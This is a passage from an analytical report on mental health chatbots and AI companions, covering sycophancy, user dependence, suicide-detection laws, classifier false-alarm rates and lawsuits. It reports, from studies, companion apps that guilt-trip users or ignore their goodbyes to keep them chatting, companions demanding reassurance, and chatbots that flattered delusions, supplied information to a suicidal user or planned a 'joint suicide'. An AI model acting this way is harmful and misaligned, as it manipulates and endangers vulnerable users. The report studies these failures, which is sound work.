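Researchers would also have to test the products as sold, because that is how people use them. If Robin and a wellness app behaved the same when run on the same model but differently as sold, the cause would be their choice of model, and changing the label would achieve nothing. It can also be difficult to tell which model produced a reply. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it re-routes sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones, so one chat may contain replies from two models.

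Products built on the same model probably inherit some of its tendency to agree, but how much can vary. All the models Moore and colleagues tested failed to correct the user who believed they were dead, as did Serena, Noni and the GPT Store's "Therapist". Their guideline-based prompt helped substantially but did not bring any model up to the therapists' level. Changing the system prompt also reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI still had to withdraw the update. A developer can go further by retraining the model, as the Dartmouth team did for Therabot with conversations written by experts. A company that only writes a prompt has less control, and its product may change whenever the model's developer releases an update.

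### Would a treatment label change the training?

A company that sells a treatment has some reason to train its chatbot for something other than users' approval. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H told the FDA's advisers that insurers pay for measurable outcomes and worry about generative AI that promotes engagement without clinical value. A company that has to show its chatbot reduces depression scores more than a control app does is worse off if the chatbot flatters patients instead of helping them, while a company that sells companion subscriptions may lose money if its chatbot annoys users.

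But user approval is much easier to train on than clinical outcomes. A trial with 1,000 patients produces 1,000 depression scores after eight weeks, and none of them shows which reply helped. The same patients could rate tens of thousands of replies in that time. So most treatment makers would probably start with a general-purpose model that another company had already trained partly on approval, then try to correct its tendency to agree with users.

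A successful trial would not prove that they had corrected it. Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the trial could provide little evidence of how the chatbot responds to a delusion. The FDA would have to ask for that evidence separately, for example by requiring tests with simulated patients whose beliefs become steadily less realistic.

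Without such tests, a treatment label could make flattery more harmful. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the apparent source of a reply, sycophancy affected people more if they saw the adviser as objective. Patients would probably see an FDA-authorised therapist as more objective than a companion called Robin, and so be more likely to believe it when it said they were right.

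## Do support and treatment products differ in how much dependence they create?

The FDA has not authorised any mental health chatbot, so it is too early to say whether an authorised treatment would create less dependence than a companion. But the products that US law treats as support already differ a good deal from one another. In one test, when users said goodbye, popular companions often pressed them to stay, while a wellness chatbot never did.

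### What counts as dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they find it hard to rely on it less and that reliance displaces other relationships, activities or care. Suppose Dana talks to Robin for an hour every evening. That is frequent use, but she might give it up for a two-week holiday without much trouble. If she feels close to Robin, turns to it when she is upset and misses it when the app is down, she is attached to it. She is dependent if she tries to cut down and can't, and stops seeing friends or puts off seeing a doctor because talking to Robin is easier.

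Attachment can be healthy, as it usually is between spouses. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment: staying close, feeling distress at separation, seeking comfort, and gaining the confidence to do other things. De Freitas argues that companion users show all four, although the evidence for the last is the weakest. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which frequent users were more attached to their companions. Attachment was associated with greater well-being but also with a less clear sense of self.

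A therapeutic alliance includes a bond, but it also needs agreed goals. Dana could have a strong bond with Robin without any goal.

Researchers' scales capture only parts of dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence on a five-point scale covering distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. They used a second scale for "problematic use", which is excessive or compulsive use that damages health or social life. They measured loneliness and contact with other people separately, since someone can feel lonely in company. A user who would only be sorry to lose something helpful could score fairly high on the emotional dependence scale without having given anything up.

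In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. At the end of the study, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness at separation than those who did not. This is a useful check on the questionnaire, but people also say goodbye out of politeness.

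Dependence is hard to judge from outside. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have displaced other people in this user's life, or the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated.

### Features that may feed dependence

A therapist is typically available for an hour a week, and patients are supposed to try things out for themselves between sessions. An AI companion removes that gap because it is available even at three in the morning and will discuss the same problem as often as the user wants. Constant availability is also the main attraction for someone who can't sleep and has nobody to call, so a company could not easily remove it without losing much of the benefit.

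The experimental evidence that memory causes attachment is weak. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, but it had little effect on most other outcomes. Four weeks of short chats may be too short to build a history that matters.

Some companions also express needs of their own. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman described a companion that constantly asked her for reassurance of her love. When another user complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs. De Freitas argues that such messages make people want to look after the companion, so leaving means abandoning someone who seems to need them as well as losing a source of comfort. This explanation is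 still largely a hypothesis, but the behavior clearly differs from good treatment, in which a therapist does not regularly ask patients for reassurance.

Apps can reward users for coming back, for instance with points for daily visits or a message that promises news. These rewards are harder to classify because treatment apps also send reminders, as Therabot did. A reminder to do a CBT exercise and a message saying "I missed you today" may bring someone back to the app equally often, but only the reminder gives them a therapeutic reason to return.

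### What companions do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) is mainly about how companion apps resist users' goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an app and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each of six apps. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

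| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five are companion apps, and 37.4 per cent of their replies were manipulative. None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Flourish is a wellness chatbot from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one, and it had no paid extras at the time. De Freitas later co-wrote a trial of Flourish, which is relevant when weighing this result.

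This is the most direct evidence that products with different purposes treat users differently, but both kinds legally count as support rather than treatment. It also doesn't show how often real users encounter these tactics, since a model wrote the user's messages. Only 11.5 per cent of real users' chats on Flourish contained a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer chats, so manipulative replies would mostly reach the people who were already most engaged.

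The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye, then leave or carry on as they chose. On average, those who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer, though by less.

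Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show dependence, because these were paid participants who didn't know the companion and stayed only an extra minute and a half. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Heavy use of these tactics might therefore drive customers away and leave a company with the users least able to quit.

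### Two four-week experiments

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial of dependence. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version that used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

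After controlling for how long people talked, both voices led to slightly less emotional dependence than text did. Personal topics also led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic, although people who discussed them ended up a little lonelier. These results are evidence against the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot or a more intimate conversation always makes people more dependent. Although people were randomly assigned, the type of chatbot affected how long they talked, so controlling for time removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

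The most often repeated finding is that heavy users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to heavy use. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT for longer, even though the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. Most participants had little dependence to study. They averaged about five minutes of use a day, and their mean dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

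Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal calculations of a single model to produce five versions of a chatbot, with personalities ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each for four weeks of short weekday conversations about either emotional matters or British politics.

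On a 100-point scale, people with the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness at separation than people with the colder ones, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Participants initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap had shrunk to four by the twentieth session. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and some participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional topics. They call this a signal of dependence, not a disorder. The warmer versions brought no measurable lasting benefit to emotional or social health over the month of use.

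Emotional conversations increased reliance by nearly nine points in this trial. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues' result for personal topics, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with politics, while Fang and colleagues compared assigned personal topics with whatever people chose to discuss. People who choose their own topics may raise the problems they most want help with.

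The moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. This makes treatment chatbots harder to design, because the level of warmth that keeps patients using one may be close to the level that creates the most attachment. The experiment also shows that a developer can change how attached people become without changing the chatbot's underlying model or marketing.

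### How relief and harm could both be real

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three co-authors, reports experiments in which chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. According to De Freitas's summary, the relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not accumulate across sessions.

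Suppose Dana's loneliness is 60 out of 100 each evening, and an hour with Robin lowers it to 45. By the next evening it is back at 60. Over six months she turns down enough invitations that friends stop asking, and her loneliness before each chat rises to 80. Robin still lowers it by 15 points, but that leaves her at 65, lonelier than she used to be before a chat. A study that measured her only before and after each chat would still find a benefit.

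This could happen, but researchers have not yet shown that it commonly does. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and continued heavy use went with less time with other people and lower well-being. The links were small. The study measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so it cannot show whether people withdrew because of the chatbot or used it because they had already withdrawn. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey.

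A randomised study from November 2026 gives better evidence that AI can displace human contact, though mostly not through companionship. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

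Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. A chatbot can therefore replace human contact even if its users aren't fond of it, and a strictly businesslike CBT program could do the same. The amount of time people spent using AI each day made no difference to the break's effect on loneliness, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more. That is another reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of dependence.

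Results from other trials are mixed. De Freitas describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. In another trial, college students who used Flourish for six weeks reported less loneliness and better well-being than students who got no app, although that comparison has the same weakness as one with a waiting list.

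The effects probably depend on who is using the product. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes Stanford research on Character.AI which suggests that people with few social ties may do worse. These people also have the most to gain from short-term relief. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher quoted in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, warns users not to assume that what feels good now will benefit them later. So far, there is experimental evidence for short-term relief. Lasting harm from companionship is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly correlational.

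### A product that should end and one that earns by continuing

A course of treatment usually has a goal that would let the patient stop. Rejoyn's programme lasts six weeks. AI companions have no equivalent goal or time limit, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait. Friendship has no endpoint either, so the trait matters mainly when someone profits from the relationship continuing.

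*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. If Dana pays monthly and recovers enough to cancel, the company loses her monthly payments. If she has bought a lifetime subscription, the company earns nothing more from it however long she talks, and still pays for the computing. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for keeping customers rather than for long conversations. Advertising rewards time in the app, but it does not reliably predict manipulation. Of the five companion apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the worst records on manipulation when users said goodbye, and Chai had the best.

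Companies that make treatment products want engagement too. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025, Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H said that insurers look for durable engagement and that people quickly abandon most digital tools. Nicholas Jacobson presented Therabot's high engagement as a success. Both had good reasons, since an app can't treat people who don't use it. But a treatment company under pressure to show engagement could add the same reminders and affectionate messages that a companion company would.

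Some people with recurring depression see a therapist for years and are better for it. A user who has talked to a therapy chatbot for three years might be dependent on it, or might be staying well because of it. Treatment should add a regular check on whether continuing still helps. If Dana's PHQ-9 score has been low for six months, a clinician can suggest meeting less often and see what happens. Robin's maker has no professional duty to suggest cutting back and has a financial reason not to.

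### A bond that serves treatment

The advisers discussed whether a treatment chatbot should form a bond with patients. The chair, Ami Bhatt, asked Jacobson whether reminding users that a chatbot is not human stops them from treating it as a person. Jacobson said Therabot's design continuously signals that it is a tool. Tom Maddox, another participant, replied that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems do. Jacobson agreed that a therapeutic bond should be expected, but argued that a well-designed chatbot should direct that bond towards treatment and away from companionship.

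This is a sensible aim. In a good bond, a chatbot could use Dana's trust to persuade her to call a friend she has been avoiding, and she would need less persuading as she got better. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the same meeting about patients whose one-sided relationships with AI tools had instead undermined their intention to see more people.

The evidence from Therabot cannot yet show which of these is more common. The strong bond its users reported is compatible with both a good therapeutic alliance and dependence, and so is their continued use after the daily prompts stopped. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to withdraw the chatbot and check some weeks later whether users had stayed well, how badly they missed it, and whether they were seeing more or fewer people.

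Products the FDA has already authorised provide little evidence about dependence on chatbots. Rejoyn and Motivista are not chatbots, and Singh and colleagues found that people depend on language models in ways that look very different from their use of traditional digital health devices. The advisory committee named dependence as a possible risk of a prescription chatbot, and wanted makers to watch for overuse after sale and warn about it on the label. But the evidence it wanted before sale concerned symptoms, daily functioning and missed dangers. If the FDA asked only for that evidence, a company could win authorisation without measuring whether patients were able to stop using the chatbot.

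### When a companion changes or disappears

Dependence is most visible when a company takes the product away. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, and companions that had been affectionate partners began answering "let's change the subject".

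De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose after the change, from about 23 to 141 a day. People posted more overall, but the share of negative posts also rose, and it did not rise in the same way a year earlier or after a different update. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company gave the feature back to people who had joined before February.

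The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite app, car or game character. Users expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app, so by mourning they seem to have meant something more specific than annoyance at a spoiled product. These were committed users, recruited through official fan channels with help from Replika's chief executive, and they were only predicting how they would feel.

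Users of a general-purpose chatbot can grieve too. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and announced its final withdrawal for February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One user quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27 per cent. Other users protested because they had built their work around the model or resented losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that many also objected to how OpenAI handled the change, including the notice it gave and the pace of the withdrawal.

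Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about losing an AI companion in five Reddit communities. People who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Those who thought the change might be reversible kept trying to repair the companion. The researchers found that no major companion platform had deliberately designed an ending. A summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists their recommendations, including advance notice, a gradual wind-down and a readable copy of the user's chats.

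Developers cannot always give users advance notice of a change. If a model encourages delusions, its developer should change it quickly, even though some users will experience the change as a loss. A farewell scene could be highly manipulative if the companion begged for its life. A plain explanation of what is changing, and whether it is permanent, seems safer.

Companies in the wellness category do not have to plan for any of this. The FDA's criteria concern a product's claims and risks, so a company can meet them and close its app the next day. Authorisation would not guarantee that a product survives either, as Pear Therapeutics' bankruptcy showed. Makers can file plans for future changes with the FDA, but these plans are meant to keep devices safe and effective, and it is unclear whether the agency would count a patient's grief over a companion's changed personality as a safety problem.

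EU device law goes somewhat further. Since January 2025, a maker that expects to stop supplying a device must normally give six months' warning if stopping could foreseeably cause serious harm. The maker has to warn regulators and the businesses and clinicians it supplies directly, so a patient who downloaded the app might not be told. Human therapists have a stronger duty, because their professional codes expect them to prepare patients for the end of treatment and help them find other care. A patient whose doctor prescribed a chatbot could at least call that doctor when it shut down.

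## Does checking for suicide risk turn a companion into a medical device?

A companion probably doesn't become a medical device if it only detects that a user has mentioned suicide and gives them the number of a crisis line. This is less certain if it scores the user's risk, tracks the score over time and adapts its conversation to the score. No regulator appears to have settled where to draw the line between the two.

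All twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Detecting these involves assessing the user's mental state, which clinicians and diagnostic devices also do, so a company that obeys state law could worry that it is giving the FDA evidence that its companion has a medical purpose.

### What four states require

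New York has one of the least specific laws. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and a referral to a crisis service. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Other states go further. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026). The starting date for Oregon's bill comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026).

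| State | How the company must detect risk | What must follow | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Referral to a crisis line | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | The same, and also for measuring "the risk of self-harm" | Reasonable efforts to refer the user to crisis services | 14 July 2026 |
| Washington | "Reasonable methods", which must also cover eating disorders | Referral by an automated or "human-mediated" reply | 1 January 2027 |
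| Oregon | "Evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Referral to the 988 crisis line, then "additional intervention" if the user persists | 1 January 2027 |

Washington asks companies to identify what users express, which a careful reader could do without clinical training. Hawaii asks them to measure a person's risk, which is much closer to a clinical assessment. A company might comply by having its companion give users a validated suicide-risk questionnaire, as a clinic would.

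Oregon also requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when deciding how a companion responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. A clinician doesn't have to deliver that response, but the better a company follows this requirement, the more its companion will behave like a treatment.

None of these laws defines "evidence-based". In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson reports knowing of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicide or self-harm outside strict clinical settings. The lack of such a method matters a great deal if Hawaii expects companies to predict what a user will do, but less if the laws only require software to recognise what the user has written.

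The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, draws a particularly awkward distinction between referral and crisis intervention. A companion must refer suicidal users to help, and refer them again, in line with clinical best practices, if the danger signs continue. But the act counts "crisis intervention" as a mental health service, and companies must take measures to stop companions from offering such services to minors unless the product is designed for that purpose and meets several conditions. Telling a suicidal 16-year-old to call 988 is presumably a referral, but talking with the same teenager through the night might be crisis intervention.

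### Testing a crisis message against the FDA's conditions

The FDA's General Wellness guidance allows a wellness product to tell users that seeing a healthcare professional may be helpful, if the notification meets four conditions. Suppose Dana tells Robin that she doesn't want to be here any more. The table shows whether each of three possible responses would meet those conditions.

| Condition | "You can call or text 988 now to talk to someone" | "This looks like severe depression. You need treatment" | A nightly check-in that shows Dana a risk score |
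|---|---|---|---|
| Names no specific disease or condition | Met | Not met | Met, if the score has a neutral name |
| Does not call the result abnormal, pathological or diagnostic | Met | Probably not met | Depends on the wording |
| Contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation | Met | Not met | Probably not met, if the score has a "high risk" band |
| Provides no ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a condition | Met | Met | Probably not met |

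The first response easily meets the third condition. Robin's software would still need an internal threshold to decide when to send the notification, but the condition concerns the notification's content.

A company could also make the message too cautious. A clinician would ask directly about suicide, but a lawyer might prefer Robin to offer "support resources" instead. Asking directly shouldn't make Robin a medical device either, since suicidal thoughts are a symptom rather than a disease, although the term "medical condition" is vague enough to leave some doubt.

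Oregon's requirement to do more for a user who persists fits the fourth condition less well. Robin has to keep checking Dana's messages to know whether she has persisted. The company could reply that it's monitoring for an emergency, not managing her depression. That seems right for a check on each new message but less convincing for a nightly questionnaire with a graph.

More generally, the conditions don't fit conversation well. They follow a passage about sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, and they apply "when outputs fall outside ranges appropriate for general wellness use". Dana's sentence has no such range, and it is her input rather than Robin's output. A classifier's risk score is a closer match, though the guidance never mentions chatbots or suicide. A company can sensibly model its crisis message on the four conditions, but it can't be sure that the FDA would apply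 them.

Failing them would not automatically make Robin a device either, because the FDA would still have to show that the company intended a medical use.

### Is detecting a crisis the same as diagnosing one?

There is a reasonable argument that checking for suicide risk makes a companion a medical device. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* notes that diagnostic AI devices assess patients as well as diagnose them. An FDA official told the agency's advisers in November 2025 that some mental health diagnostic tools analyse conversation, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting. A crisis detector also analyses conversation and draws a conclusion about the user's mental state.

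But the official also stressed the product's intended diagnostic role, which favours the companion company. A teacher who hears a pupil talk about suicide and calls for help has assessed the pupil in some sense, but has not diagnosed anything. The company can also point to a non-medical reason for its detector, since state law forbids it to operate without one. That defence covers only what the law requires, so it would not cover advertising Robin as a way to "monitor your suicide risk", which would be a medical claim.

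The FDA assesses software function by function, so even if it regarded the detector as a device, the rest of Robin could stay outside the rules. The agency already chooses not to enforce those rules against software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions. Acting against a hotline referral that twelve states require would be strange. A company has more reason to worry if its software grades severity and chooses an intervention to match.

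State regulators are unlikely to resolve this question. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under the state's companion law in August 2026, Tobey and colleagues report, but a state cannot decide what counts as a device under federal law.

State laws are also inconsistent about who may use such software. Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". A psychologist in Chicago therefore could not give clients a chatbot that flags suicidal messages, though California requires companies to build this feature into their companion chatbots. Rhode Island has passed both a companion law and an AI therapy law closely modelled on Illinois's. If the therapy law includes this clause, companion companies in Rhode Island will have to use AI to flag suicidal messages, but psychologists there may not.

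The Illinois clause could also discourage companies from involving clinicians. If Robin's maker hired a licensed social worker in Illinois to review alerts, that person would be relying on AI to detect a mental state. The company could argue that the clause does not apply because reviewing alerts isn't therapy. It could also avoid the issue by hiring someone without a licence, but the legislature is unlikely to have wanted that.

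### How a crisis protocol works

A typical protocol starts with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a message is to express suicidal thoughts. It might give "this meeting is killing me" a score of 0.02 and "I've written the note" a score of 0.8. The classifier can be a small separate model or the chatbot's own model with special instructions. It works better if it also reads the preceding messages, because "I've written the note" means something else in a conversation about a school trip.

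The developer then sets a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the software acts. It may replace the chatbot's reply with a fixed message, instruct the model to respond in a particular way, or pass the conversation to a safer model. The software should also check the chatbot's own replies, since the purpose of these laws is both to detect self-harm and to keep companions from encouraging it.

The next step is a referral. Oregon requires contact details and a link for 988, and lets companies offer users under 25 a youth peer-support line instead. Hanson notes that no state sets a specific threshold for ending the conversation. That is probably wise, because a user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected if the conversation suddenly ends.

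Human review is the most expensive step, and Washington allows companies to skip it. A reviewer can recognise a joke or a song lyric and notice a hint the classifier missed, but only in conversations selected for review. Review also means strangers read some of the most private things a user has written. Hanson points out that an inference about someone's mental state can itself be protected health data under privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut. A company may therefore have to collect sensitive information to satisfy one law and limit its use under another.

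### How many alerts would be wrong?

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when true crises are rare. This example assumes that Robin has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are in a suicidal crisis. That rate, 0.15 per cent, is in line with OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT users. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of true crises detected) | 90% | 70% |
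| False-alarm rate (share of other users flagged) | 1% | 0.1% |
| True crises detected | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| True crises missed | 150 | 450 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 88% | 49% |

At the low threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 99 per cent of the users who are not in crisis, but nearly nine in ten of its alerts are false alarms. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses another 300 people in crisis.

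The right threshold depends on how the company responds to an alert. If an alert only adds a line about 988 to Robin's reply, 9,985 false alarms are acceptable in exchange for finding 300 more people. If an employee spends two minutes on each alert, the low threshold means about 378 hours of work a week and the high one about 68. If the company sends the police to a user's home, even the high threshold would be indefensible without further checks. A sensible protocol would therefore use several thresholds, with a higher one for each more intrusive response.

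These rates apply to users, but classifiers usually run on individual messages. If each user sends 100 messages a week, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 will flag about 1 per cent of the users who are not in crisis each week. To keep that rate the same, a companion whose users talk for hours needs a more accurate classifier than a chatbot that people open twice a week.

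The calculation also shows a weakness in the laws of California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington, which require companies to report how many referrals they made. With the low threshold, Robin's maker would report 11,335 referrals in a week, without having to say that only 1,350 went to people in crisis or that Robin missed 150 others who were. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes more useful requests from the FDA's advisers, who wanted makers of therapy chatbots to measure missed adverse events openly and to count suicidal thoughts and self-injury as safety events.

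### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Published tests suggest that general-purpose chatbots have become better at answering explicit statements about suicide but still miss indirect ones. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media worked with Stanford University researchers to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that they spent four months on the tests and used versions for teenagers where possible. They found that the chatbots handled explicit suicide and self-harm content better than before, but still rated the overall risk to teenagers "unacceptable".

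The trade publication TechInformed highlighted two problems. The chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", or hints spread across a conversation, and their answers got worse as conversations grew longer. These problems can reinforce each other. A user might mention giving away a dog, then paying off old debts, then feeling calm for the first time in months. A classifier that scores each message separately could rate all three as harmless, although together they would worry most clinicians.

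The chatbot's own replies can also become less safe in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Two months later, it reported that an updated model met its own standards in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The decline in safety over long conversations matters most for companions, because their makers design them for conversations that continue for months.

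Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to stated intentions but inconsistently to passive thoughts of death. One test message was "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The model answered it as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. If a law requires companies to detect "expressions" of suicidal thoughts, it is unclear whether that message counts.

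The evidence on companions and products sold for mental health is thinner. Slides on companion risks for minors from WaTech (2025), Washington State's technology agency, list other Common Sense Media tests in which chatbots encouraged suicidal behaviour and planned a "joint suicide". The 2025 study by Moore and colleagues that tested chatbots on delusions also included a message that mentioned a lost job and then asked for information a suicidal person might want. Noni, a chatbot from the support platform 7cups, said it was sorry about the job and supplied the information. Neither result shows how often such failures happen, and the products and models have changed since. But they show that a mental health label did not guarantee a working crisis protocol.

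### Lawsuits over deaths

Most of the wrongful-death suits accuse companies of responding badly to signs of suicide, and no court has yet decided the main question of liability. Sewell Setzer's family agreed to settle with Character.ai and Google in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October 2026, in one of three cases that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into a single California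 proceeding, which lawyers expect the newest cases to join. Eight state attorneys general also sued that week, mainly over OpenAI's claims that its products were safe. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who were still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

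## Can rules be tied to what a chatbot does instead of what its maker claims?

Twelve US states now regulate companion chatbots by their features and conduct, so most of the duties apply even if the maker never mentions health. But in the four states compared here, the rules on manipulation and dependence protect only minors. A tester could quickly count some of the behaviours the laws name, but others can't be identified from a transcript.

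### What makes a chatbot a companion in law

Most of the twelve laws cover chatbots that have humanlike features and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, according to Tobey and colleagues. California's law covers only those that can also meet a user's social needs. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Robin fits both states' definitions, regardless of how its store page describes it.

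ChatGPT is a harder case. It replies in a humanlike way and can remember its users, so it seems to meet California's definition, which depends on what the system can do. OpenAI could argue that it never designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, so New York's law doesn't apply. The maker's purpose therefore still matters in New York, although it is judged by the product's design rather than its advertising.

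Colorado started from a much wider definition. The bill summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) describes any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". That could include a homework helper, so the act has a long list of exemptions, such as business software and characters in video games.

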